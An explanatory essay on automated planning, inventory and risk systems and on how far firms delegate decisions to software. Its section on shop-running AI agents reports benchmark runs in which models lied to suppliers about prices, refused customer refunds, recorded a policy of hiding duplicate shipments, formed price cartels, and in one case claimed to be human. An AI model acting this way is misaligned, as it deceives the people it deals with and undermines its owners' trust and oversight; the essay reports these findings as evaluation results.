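# Automated networks that plan, manage risk and run production, and the loss of human oversight

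## What is handed over, and how far

Companies, markets and utilities increasingly let connected software take decisions that employees used to take one at a time. Reordering stock is one example. Suppose a warehouse sells about 100 electric kettles a week and the supplier needs three weeks to deliver. A planner with a spreadsheet multiplies the two, adds 80 kettles in case of a busy week or a late lorry, and gets a reorder point of 380. When the stock on the shelf and on order falls to that number, the planner usually orders 400 more, or perhaps 500 if a colleague in marketing has mentioned a promotion.

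Software can take over a planner's ordering in stages. At first it only forecasts sales. Later it proposes a quantity, which the planner accepts or changes, and then it writes the purchase order for the planner to approve with a click. Finally, it sends the order itself, records sales and reorders, while the planner looks at a list of exceptions. The calculations may hardly change between stages, but by the last one a supplier can ship 400 kettles without anyone having decided to order them.

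An automated network is connected software, sometimes with machines attached, that senses, decides and acts with little or no human approval of individual decisions. The kettle system becomes part of one when the supplier's software accepts the order and reschedules a production line in response. The kettle system also runs in a closed loop, measuring the result of its own action (the stock after delivery) and acting again without waiting for a person. Delegation means giving a system the power to make and carry out a class of decisions on someone's behalf, such as every kettle order below £10,000. That ceiling is a hard limit, meaning a fixed rule outside the decision model that blocks actions beyond a set size, price or physical range. An override is a person's change to a system's decision, such as a planner changing the system's 400 to 250. Human oversight is the wider ability of people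 to understand what a system is doing and to correct, stop or reverse it in time.

How much time people have to intervene depends on the kind of decision. Planning decisions settle what a firm will need and when, and the planner can usually cancel a kettle order until the supplier ships it. Risk decisions settle how much the firm can afford to lose, for example how much it will owe one supplier or how large a position a trading desk may hold. Risk software often blocks or shrinks what another system proposes, sometimes within a fraction of a second. Production decisions control equipment, such as the temperature of the machine that moulds the kettle's body or the output of the power station that supplies it. These decisions may come many times a second, and nobody can reverse the moulding once it is done.

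### Formal and real authority

A planner who signs every order does not necessarily control the orders. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but will hold back if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

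Their model puts this in a few symbols. The boss learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed boss picks the option that is best for the boss, worth B. An uninformed boss approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, which on average is worth only αB, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the two parties' interests agree. The boss's expected payoff is then

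E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of becoming informed. The subordinate has the real say in a share (1 − E)·e of the decisions.

Suppose the warehouse planner, who has thousands of products, can properly examine one order in twenty (E = 0.05), and the software has good enough data for nine in ten (e = 0.9). The software then effectively settles 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, of the orders, although the planner still signs all of them. A sensible firm would not pay for a planner who examines everything, because in the model the effort needed for each further step towards certainty rises without limit. Aghion and Tirole conclude that, in a sense, even the best-run organisations always operate in overload.

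Their model fits software imperfectly. The subordinate in it is a person with a career to think about, and giving that person formal authority encourages them to go and find things out, which an ordering system doesn't need. The system's α falls below 1 for other reasons, for example because someone set it to minimise storage costs when the firm also cares about never running out for its largest customer. The argument about information still applies well. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends it to AI that supports managers' decisions, and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers keep the sign-off. For example, a planner who chooses among three suggested quantities has let the software decide which three to consider.

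Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England committee that oversees financial stability, made a similar argument in a November 2026 speech about AI agents. These are systems built on a language model that carry out many steps towards a goal by themselves. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), Hall accepted that agents may bring a "new age of delegation", but stressed that delegation is old, and so is the risk that whoever is given a task will pursue a different goal.

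### Five roles for the human

Delegation comes in degrees, and engineers have long had scales for it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), requested by the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, uses those five roles to describe where retail finance is heading.

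| Role of the human | The kettle order | What the planner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The planner asks the software for last year's sales and works out the quantity | Everything; the software only helps on request |
| Collaborator | The software drafts an order for 400, the planner raises it to 500, the software recalculates the delivery dates | Edit anything and take over at any point |
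| Consultant | The software runs the ordering and prompts the planner for what it lacks, such as whether a shortage would be worse than a surplus this month | Supply knowledge and preferences |
| Approver | The software prepares the purchase order and holds it for a signature if it is large or unusual | Sign or refuse |
| Observer | The software orders within limits that the firm set in advance, and logs what it did | Read the log, change the limits, switch the system off |

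Mills uses the word "consultant" in two ways. In the review's summary, the AI is the consultant. It compares options and recommends one, and the human decides. In the review's diagram, as in the scale of Feng and colleagues, the human is the consultant and the AI leads. In the warehouse, the planner still picks the number under the summary's definition, but under the diagram's, the software picks it based on the planner's answers. The diagram's version fits a scale of rising autonomy better.

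The software gains formal authority over individual orders only when the planner becomes an observer or, for small orders, an approver who never sees them. It can gain real authority much sooner. Feng and colleagues list preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem at the approver level. Their observer can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch, while Mills lets the observer step in when a system leaves its agreed limits. An off switch alone is crude in a warehouse because it stops the good orders along with the bad ones.

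A system's place on the scale is also a choice. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without the user, which is separate from the agent's capability. The same forecasting model could be used at all five levels. Greater capability does create pressure to give systems more autonomy. Mills cites measurements by the research organisation METR of the longest software tasks that leading models complete alone, based on how long a person would need. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. However, those figures are for a success rate of about 50%, and a firm would lose its customers if only half its orders were right.

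Mills expects more automation where tasks are routine and easy to reverse, and stronger controls where an action is large or matters to a customer. The review does not expect everything to end at the observer level, and it warns that responsibility becomes harder to trace the further a system moves along the scale.

### Smart networks and their promised benefits

The case for full automation is older than AI agents. In *Blockchain Financial Networks*, the technology theorist Melanie Swan (2015) made an early version of it for blockchains, which are transaction records that many computers maintain jointly without a central bookkeeper. She described a financial system in which software would transfer money, assets and contracts automatically, "with greater precision, automation, and lower-risk". Assets would change hands at once instead of after three days, leaving less time for the other side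 of a deal to default. Swan saw this as part of a shift from a "labor economy" to an "automation economy".

*Smart Network Field Theory* (Swan and dos Santos, 2018) extended the idea from finance to infrastructure in general. It calls automated networks "smart networks" and defines them as "intelligent autonomously-operating networks" that make probabilistic guesses about the state of the world and act on them. The kettle system does this when it guesses next month's demand and spends money based on that guess. The paper lists eleven types of smart network. It counts algorithmic trading, automated advertising auctions and power grids that rebalance themselves among those that already existed, and describes supply chains that source, order, ship, receive and pay automatically as still emerging.

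Swan and dos Santos expected that operators could coordinate a huge fleet of items as if it were one unit, and manage risk predictively by detecting when a system is approaching a critical point. They also mention "programmable risk"; the hope, roughly, is that a firm can write its tolerance for loss into the same code that moves the money. They acknowledge that they develop the theory qualitatively, and the 2015 essay contains no measurements. They want better monitoring partly because of the dangers they list, including flash crashes (sudden, very fast falls in market prices) and financial contagion.

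Later advocates have added speed and scale. In *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, Gieger and Metzger (2026) write that detecting a disruption, deciding, acting and learning once took days and can now take minutes. Metzger is an executive at SAP, which sells software for running supply chains. Gieger and Metzger also warn that a badly governed system can make wrong decisions faster and in greater numbers, and that firms with similar data and software could all rush to the same suppliers.

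These claims can all be tested. A more precise system should leave fewer empty shelves and fewer unsold kettles than a human planner with the same data. Speed is easy to measure but also easy to overrate, because placing a wrong order sooner doesn't help. Scale is a benefit only if the system orders the ten-thousandth product as carefully as the first. Programmable risk is tested when demand or prices leave the range the limits were designed for, so quiet weeks prove very little about it.

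### How much firms delegate now

The most detailed counts come from finance. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (April 2026) draws on a survey of 352 financial firms around the world, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the firms, 81% were adopting AI at some level and 52% were adopting AI agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along. Loss of human oversight was a risk named by 55%. Firms took part voluntarily and rated themselves, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented. The adoption figures also do not separate firms that use agents to draft emails from firms that use them to pay invoices. Mills complains that sellers now put the label "agentic" on old rule-based software with little autonomy.

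British regulators have asked the more useful question of what the agents may do. The Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) came out on 26 October, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown for the 105 firms that completed the full survey:

| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
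| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

No more than 9% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the *Financial Times*.

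The 2% is the figure the press has reported most widely, and it amounts to about two firms. It is a share of firms, so it does not measure the number or size of the decisions. The 46% may matter more. A system that reorders kettles whenever stock falls to 380 executes an action within a predefined rule. If nobody approves the individual order, the system is an automated network by any reasonable definition, but it would not be counted in the 2%.

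The figure can't be compared directly with the 2% in the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), so the match doesn't show that nothing changed. In 2024, 118 firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses and fully autonomous decision-making in 2%. The regulators were then counting AI uses of every sort, whereas in 2026 they counted firms with a certain kind of agent. Legal 500 points out that the mix of respondents also changed. The results describe only the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

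Other surveys report far higher numbers. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy, or about 58% of all the firms. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions and 21% let them initiate financial transactions. EY is a consultancy with an interest in the subject, and its respondents judged for themselves what counts as material. These results need not contradict the British ones, because unqualified "autonomy" can cover everything from a fixed reorder rule upwards, and banks may well be more cautious than the other organisations in EY's sample. Only 65% of that sample reported being able to halt an agent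 immediately, so some of them may lack even the observer's off switch.

Surveys of AI agents also miss older software that took over tasks from people long ago. Swan and dos Santos put high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell without a person approving each trade, at 55% of US share trading volume in 2018. A bank can truthfully report that no AI agent decides its trades even if conventional algorithms execute thousands of them an hour.

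Gieger and Metzger quote two forecasts, neither of which measures how much decision-making companies have handed over. The research firm Gartner expects spending on supply chain software with agentic features to grow from under $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion by 2030, and the consultancy McKinsey estimates that such AI could cut the cost of goods sold by 4–7%. Gartner's total will include companies that buy the software but still have a planner approve every order.

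All these percentages concern formal authority, meaning what firms permit. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) highlights a result from the British survey that reveals more about real authority. 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they built themselves, but only 24% did for systems from outside suppliers, where most relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract instead. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that firms rate as most important. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this means E is low for many of the systems that matter most, and a person who signs off their recommendations may be deciding little.

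## How planning systems turn forecasts into orders

The planner in the kettle warehouse added 80 kettles to the reorder point by judgement. A planning system calculates that margin from past sales and from what the firm loses when it runs out or overstocks. The system repeatedly collects sales data, forecasts demand, sets a stock target, places an order and receives the delivery, and it periodically retrains on the new data. An error at any step carries over into the next, so a person who sees only the final order will struggle to tell where it began.

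### Sales records and hidden demand

Sales records understate demand whenever a product runs out. If a shop sells out of kettles at midday after 60 sales, the record shows 60, although perhaps 120 people wanted one that day. Software that treats sales as demand will forecast and order too few, the shop will run out again, and the new records will seem to confirm the forecast.

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, corrects for this by extrapolating from the time at which the stock ran out, according to *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026). Amazon uses page views, because people still open the page of a product that is out of stock, according to *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022). If 1 visitor in 20 buys the kettle when it is available, then 600 visits while it is unavailable suggest 30 missed sales. Both corrections are guesses. Page views, for example,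 can overstate demand because one customer may open the page five times to see whether the kettle is back.

Sellers rarely recover the missed sales. Madeka and colleagues cite surveys in which only 15–23% of customers were willing to delay a purchase when an item was out of stock.

### From a forecast to a target

Setting a target requires a forecast of average demand and an estimate of how far demand might stray from that average. Suppose a larger retailer sells an average of 100 kettles a day, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 20, and one day's sales have no bearing on the next day's. The system reviews the stock every 4 days, and a delivery takes 5 days. Everything in the warehouse or on its way, including today's order, has to last 9 days, because the next order goes out on day 4 and arrives on day 9.

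Total demand over those 9 days averages 900. Its standard deviation is 20 × √9 = 60, less than 9 × 20 = 180, because days of high and low demand partly cancel out.

The right target depends on two costs. Running out costs b for each kettle that a customer wanted and couldn't buy, and overstocking costs h for each kettle left over. Suppose the target is S and the firm considers one more kettle. If demand D turns out higher than S, the extra kettle saves b. Otherwise it sits in the warehouse and costs h. Adding kettles pays until the expected saving equals the expected cost, b × P(D > S) = h × P(D ≤ S), which gives

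P(D ≤ S) = b/(b + h).

The right-hand side is known as the critical ratio. With b = 4 and h = 1, it is 4/5, so the firm should hold enough to meet demand in 80% of the 9-day periods. If demand follows a bell curve, that point lies 0.84 standard deviations above the average:

S = 900 + 0.84 × 60 ≈ 950.

The order is the target minus the stock already held or on the way. If the target is 950 kettles, a retailer with 300 in the warehouse and 250 in transit orders 400. If it already had 1,000 kettles, it would order none.

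At this target, the retailer can expect to run out in about one period in five. A planner who sees an empty shelf therefore can't conclude that the system has failed. The planner would need data from many periods to tell a badly set target from bad luck.

The target is also only as good as its assumptions:

| Assumption | Standard deviation over the period | Critical ratio | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
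| As above | 60 | 0.80 | about 950 |
| A shortage costs 19 instead of 4 | 60 | 0.95 | about 1,000 |
| Demand on all nine days rises and falls together | 180 | 0.80 | about 1,050 |
| Delivery takes 5 days on average, with a standard deviation of 2 days | 209 | 0.80 | about 1,080 |

The last row combines the variation in demand with the variation in delivery time, √(9 × 20² + 100² × 2²) ≈ 209. In this example, the unreliable supplier contributes far more than unpredictable customers do, so a system with an excellent demand forecast can still run out of stock if it doesn't allow for late deliveries.

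Firms choose which costs to count. One baseline formula used by Madeka and colleagues sets b to the lost profit margin and h to the cost of tying up capital. For a kettle that costs £20 and sells for £30, with a capital cost of 1% per period, the critical ratio is 10/10.2, or 0.98, and the target rises to about 1,020. A firm that also counts storage or the risk that the kettle model becomes obsolete would get a lower target from the same forecast.

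The formula also treats customers as if they waited for the next delivery when an item is sold out. When they go elsewhere instead, their demand uses up no stock, so more is left over than the formula predicts. Madeka and colleagues cite work showing that, as delivery times lengthen, ordering the same amount every time can work better than ordering up to a target. Problems like this are the main reason large retailers have tried to train software to find good orders by trial and error.

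### How DeepStock learns the target

Conventional planning software forecasts demand first and then calculates the order. DeepStock, Alibaba's system, does both with a neural network, which is a very large formula whose settings a computer tunes on past data. The network takes in 190 numbers that describe a product and its circumstances, such as its profit margin, delivery time and upcoming promotions, as well as the current stock. It produces a target, and a fixed rule turns the target into an order:

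order = max(target − total inventory, 0).

Total inventory includes shipments on their way, as in the kettle example. A second rule ties the target to the product's sales. The network produces a constant and four weights, one each for short- and long-term past demand and short- and long-term forecasts, and the target is the weighted sum plus the constant. Suppose past demand was 100 kettles a day on both measures and the forecasts are 110 and 105. With weights of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a constant of 50, the target is 100 + 200 + 440 + 210 + 50 = 1,000. With the same weights and constant, a product that sells a tenth as much gets a target of 145, because everything except the constant shrinks in proportion to sales. This helps one network handle both bestsellers and products that hardly sell.

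Alibaba trains the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts itself to score better. A simulator replays past demand and calculates how much stock would have remained each day under the network's orders. In one internal test, Alibaba trained the network on 50,000 product histories from July to September 2024 and tested it on 5,000 from February to April 2025.

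The score combines the stockout rate (the share of days that end with nothing left) with the turnover time (average stock divided by average daily sales, or roughly how many days an item stays in stock). It leaves out b and h, which Xie and colleagues consider too hard to quantify in practice. In the internal test, cutting the stockout rate by one percentage point counted about as much as cutting the turnover time by two days, and whoever sets that weighting at Alibaba affects more orders than any buyer could.

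Without the two rules, the same training method increased the share of days that products were out of stock by 10.1 percentage points in the test, and held stock for 6.1 days longer. Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, concludes that AI does not manage inventory best when it has complete freedom.

However, neither rule is a hard limit. The network can still set an absurd target, and Xie and colleagues note that it could in principle learn to undo the rules altogether. The rules steer training away from obvious mistakes, such as placing a large order when the warehouse is already full. They also make the system easier to supervise, since a planner can check a target of 950 against recent sales more easily than an order for 400.

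### What Alibaba measured

Alibaba owns the stock of over 100,000 products on Tmall, its online marketplace, and keeps it in about 20 main warehouses. That makes more than a million product-warehouse pairs, each needing regular ordering decisions.

The first trial, in July 2024, covered 10% of the imported products. Xie and colleagues compared changes in these products' performance with changes in the other 90% over the same period. The pilot products' stockout rate fell by 0.83% and their turnover time by 9.53 days relative to the rest. Alibaba had picked these products because they had problems and plenty of room for improvement. Products that are performing at their worst tend to recover somewhat without intervention, so part of the 9.53-day reduction may not be due to DeepStock.

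The gains estimated from the April 2025 rollout were more modest. DeepStock took over all the imported products and 87% of the domestic ones, which left no good comparison group, so Alibaba simulated what the previous software would have ordered that month. By this estimate, DeepStock cut turnover time by an average of one day for imported products and two days for domestic ones, with no distinguishable change in stockouts. The reduction was largest for the bestselling domestic products, at about four days.

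Assuming an average stock worth 5 billion RMB, Alibaba estimates that it now holds 350 million RMB less, a reduction of 7%. It saves only the cost of financing that 350 million RMB of stock, about 13.3 million RMB a year.

In July and August 2025, turnover time for imported products was 20% lower than in the same months of 2024, though Xie and colleagues acknowledge that many other things may have changed in between. They chose those months because Tmall holds no major promotions then, which makes the years easier to compare but gives little evidence of how the system performs during a rush. Alibaba aims to retrain the network every month and a half on the latest 90 days of data, so a network may also be used during a big promotion without having been trained on one.

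By October 2025 DeepStock covered all of the more than one million product-warehouse pairs, but the share of orders that go out without a person changing them could be lower. The gains are relative to the software DeepStock replaced, which was either an earlier system trained by reinforcement learning or a conventional forecast-and-calculate program. Domestic products improved more, partly because their old program was cruder. The results don't show how DeepStock would compare with a human buyer.

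A single network for all products is cheaper to run than Alibaba's earlier approach, which needed separate networks for different product groups and a dedicated team of scientists to maintain them. But a training mistake can now affect every product at once.

### Amazon's trials

In a stronger test, Madeka and colleagues at Amazon randomly assigned 10,000 products to either a trained policy or the company's existing formula-based system and followed them for 26 weeks. Products under the trained policy had about 12% less stock, plus or minus 6 percentage points, and the change in revenue was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

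Their simulations suggest that a better formula might have achieved some of this too. They compared each method with an imaginary planner who knows the future. The existing type of formula earned 65% of what that planner would earn, and the trained policy earned 79%. A simple manual adjustment for delivery times raised the formula's share to 74%, but the real-world trial did not include the adjusted formula.

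The later results are mixed. Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, describe the first trial again, with a slightly different estimate, and add two more:

| Change against the existing system | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock held | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Sales | No clear change | +3.4% | +1.8% |
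| Reward (sales revenue minus the cost of stock bought) | No clear change | +3.5% | +2.7% |

Trials 2 and 3 used a new version of the policy. The simulator for the first version had assumed that each order arrives complete and in one delivery, but suppliers split orders over several weeks, send 75 units when Amazon asks for 100, or insist on full cases. The new simulator included all this, and the policy trained in it ordered more where suppliers tended to fall short. It made more money by holding more stock, so trained policies do not always reduce inventory. The researchers had expected the policy in trial 3 to hold about as much stock as the existing system, but it held 3.3% more.

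A policy trained in a simulator learns from the simulator's assumptions, including any that are wrong. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, lists the need for accurate simulators among the main limits of reinforcement learning, and warns that training can settle on a poor policy without any diagnostic sign. Amazon's simulator assumes that its orders do not affect demand, prices or delivery times. That is reasonable for one product among thousands, but less so when a very large buyer's orders change what its suppliers do. In the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain, orders can swing widely when each company reacts to the others.

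### Software against human buyers

*AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares an earlier Alibaba system with the company's human buyers. The buyers used to receive recommendations from an algorithm, which they could ignore. Alibaba then tried a system in which the recommendations were final. Liu and colleagues report that the algorithms had lower out-of-stock rates than the human buyers and held less stock. The software learned how individual suppliers behave, including how long they take and how much of an order they deliver.

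This is direct evidence for delegation, but it comes from one company whose own staff took part in the research. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where co-author Linwei Xin worked, each buyer at Tmall had previously managed up to thousands of products, many of which rarely sold. The number per buyer fell by 70%, and algorithms took over all the slow-moving products. By November 2021 the algorithms were reordering more than half of everything on Tmall.

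Xin still saw a need for buyers. Suppliers share inside information that no model captures, and products with frequent promotions and price changes require coordination with marketing. The kettle planner who raises an order to 500 after talking to a colleague is doing this kind of work. Making recommendations final eliminates both this work and the buyers' mistakes, and only experiments on human overrides can show which matters more.

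DeepStock's full coverage four years later suggests that Alibaba found ways to automate much of what Xin had reserved for people. For example, the network now takes promotions as an input, though a conversation with a supplier is harder to express as a number.

### AI agents that run a shop

AI agents can hold such conversations. An agent built on a language model can search for suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and answer complaints, none of which DeepStock can do. The agent can also go wrong in many more ways, because its output is not limited to a quantity.

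In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, had a notes tool because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. It could chat with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Anthropic says Andon Labs played the wholesaler without the agent knowing. According to the agent's instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in a post also titled *Project Vend*, the storeroom held about 30 of each product and the agent should not order far more than that. This instruction was only a request to the model and would not itself block an order for 300.

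Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the first phase Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in the second phase, with newer models and more elaborate software around them, the business became profitable and weeks with negative margins largely disappeared. Because the models and the software changed together, the improvement can't be credited to either alone.

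Andon Labs also runs a simulated version. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the original test, in which agents had to stock a vending machine, set prices and pay daily fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, two leading models at the time, made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops from which it rarely recovered. The failures had no clear link to when the model's working memory filled up, so running out of memory did not seem to be the cause.

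The best newer models no longer fail this way in the simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder test, with suppliers who overcharge or go out of business, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Each agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. The top models work at a steady rate throughout the year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515.

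Newer models don't always do better, though. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* reported six runs for each of three new models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, xAI's Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. Opus 5.5 earned less than its predecessor, Opus 5, which had averaged $11,182. The runs were few and their results varied widely, so small differences between these averages mean little.

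Dishonesty has been a more persistent problem than forgetfulness. All three models lied to suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested and been refused, and the new supplier matched it. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also refused refunds to customers, and Grok wrote this into its notes as a policy to hide duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning showed that it had made up the number on purpose.

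The models improved more clearly on price-fixing. Andon Labs also lets agents run competing vending machines at the same location and email each other. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. In one test from the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, and GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude either. GPT models got worse on lying. GPT-6 Astra never lied, but GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers.

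The instructions may explain some of this, because they tell the agent that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. A real shop owner also cares about keeping suppliers and staying out of court, so the interests of owner and agent diverge, much as those of boss and subordinate do in Aghion and Tirole's model. Opus 5.5's refusal to join cartels shows that models do not always pursue the stated goal by every available means, but an owner would be unwise to rely on such refusals.

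Agents also cost more to run than trained policies. A simulated year costs $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, one agent for each of Alibaba's million product-warehouse pairs would cost over $100 million a year, while DeepStock's estimated saving is roughly $2 million. The real cost would be lower because one agent could manage many products, but paying for an agent that can negotiate still makes little sense for routine restocking.

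Real shops are still harder for AI agents to run than simulated ones. Since April 2026, a Claude-based agent called Luna has managed a San Francisco store for Andon Labs with a budget of $100,000. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* describes how Luna wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it, and took no decisive action about an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts until Andon Labs told it to check its own rules. Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, sees agents' frequent failure to act without prompting as a persistent weakness. The store was making sales but no profit.

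Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets AI models invent and run their own businesses with real customers. Its early results include Santa Picked Up, a service that made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two sales and lost $503.

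## How automated risk management works and fails

A risk system works alongside the planning system and limits how much the firm can lose. Suppose a wholesaler sells kettles on credit and lets a chain of shops owe it up to £50,000. The chain owes £42,000 and orders another £10,000 worth. The software estimates that the wholesaler could lose up to £52,000 if it filled the order and the chain went bust, which is over the limit. It can then cut the order to £8,000, buy insurance against non-payment, or block the order until the chain pays.

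Banks and trading firms follow the same steps, often thousands of times a day. The comparison is simple, so most of the effort goes into the estimate. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 54% of financial firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling, which includes estimating how likely a borrower is to default.

### Value at risk

Value at risk is a common estimate for positions whose price changes daily. It is the loss that a position has only a small, stated probability of exceeding over a stated period. If a fund's one-day 99% value at risk is $1 million, it expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year.

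The simplest way to calculate it assumes that daily returns follow a bell curve centred on zero. On such a curve, 1% of outcomes lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so

value at risk = 2.33 × σ × V,

where V is the value of the position and σ is its volatility, the standard deviation of its daily returns. A fund with a limit of $1 million and a daily volatility of 1% can hold 1,000,000 / (2.33 × 0.01), or about $43 million. If volatility rises to 2%, it can hold only about $21.5 million. The system must then sell half the position, even if the fund has lost nothing and its managers think the price will recover.

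Value at risk does not measure how large the losses will be on the worst 1% of days. A fund that loses $1.1 million on those days can have the same value at risk as one that loses $20 million. The bell curve also greatly underestimates how often large moves happen. With a daily volatility of 1%, it predicts a one-day fall of 5% or more about once in 14,000 years of trading, but such falls are much more common in real markets. The fund with $43 million would lose $2.15 million in a 5% fall, more than twice its limit.

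Another weakness is that the estimate of σ comes from past prices. After a long calm period the estimate is low, so the formula allows the largest positions when the recent data include the least market turmoil.

### When many funds sell together

A single fund can usually sell $21.5 million without moving the price much. Suppose instead that 20 funds each hold $43 million of the same asset, use the same formula and have the same limit. Each updates its volatility estimate daily, giving the latest day's squared return a weight of 6% and the previous estimate 94%. Every $100 million of forced sales pushes the next day's price down by 1.5%. Bad news then causes a 5% fall:

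| Day | Price fall | New volatility estimate | Largest position allowed per fund | Forced sales by all 20 funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.56% | $27.5 million | $266 million |
| 2 | 4.0% | 1.80% | $23.8 million | $52 million |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.76% | $24.4 million | None |

The news causes the price fall on day 1, and the funds' own risk systems cause the rest. Each system treats the fall on day 2 as new evidence of danger, although the other systems' sales caused it. The selling soon fades in this example because each round is much smaller than the last. If buyers are scarcer and every $100 million of sales pushes the price down by 3%, the total fall is 17% instead of 9.5%.

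The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen described loops of this kind as liquidity spirals in 2009. Their strength depends on how many further dollars of forced sales each dollar of forced sales triggers. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, calls this number the branching ratio, λ. If it stays constant and below 1, an initial wave of sales V₀ grows to a total of

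V₀ / (1 − λ).

A λ of 0.1 adds about 11% to the initial sales, and a λ of 0.9 multiplies them by ten. If λ is 1 or more, sales continue until buyers return or the leveraged positions run out.

### Automatic liquidation in crypto markets

Funds can often ask a risk committee to raise a limit for a few days. Crypto lending and derivatives leave much less room for discretion, because software sells a customer's assets as soon as a ratio crosses a set threshold.

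Crypto loans require collateral worth more than the loan. The BIS, an international organisation owned by central banks, describes one company's terms in *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries* (2026). Customers can borrow up to 78% of the value of their collateral. If the loan reaches 85% of that value, they get a margin call, which is a demand for more collateral. At 91%, the company sells the collateral. A customer who deposits $10,000 of crypto and borrows the maximum of $7,800 gets a margin call when the collateral falls to about $9,180. The company sells it at about $8,570, after a drop of about 14%.

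Derivatives can have far thinner margins. The most popular contract is the perpetual future, a bet on an asset's price with no expiry date. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position. A 10% fall would wipe out the collateral, so the exchange closes the position when the price has fallen 9%. If it can sell at between 9% and 10% below the starting price, nobody else loses money. But if the price jumps straight to 12% below, the loss is $1,200 and somebody else has to cover the missing $200.

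Exchanges first use an insurance fund to cover losses. If that runs out, they turn to auto-deleveraging, which closes the positions of traders on the winning side, usually starting with those whose profit multiplied by leverage is highest. Traditional clearing houses also share out such losses, but Chitra notes that they generally do so manually and settle disputes in court, whereas auto-deleveraging is automatic and irreversible. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that crypto exchanges often can't recover money from customers later, so a rule has to restore solvency immediately.

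According to the BIS, some companies let customers, including retail customers, take positions of up to 150 times their collateral. At that level, a price fall of less than 0.7% uses up all the collateral. Companies usually don't guarantee customers a warning before selling.

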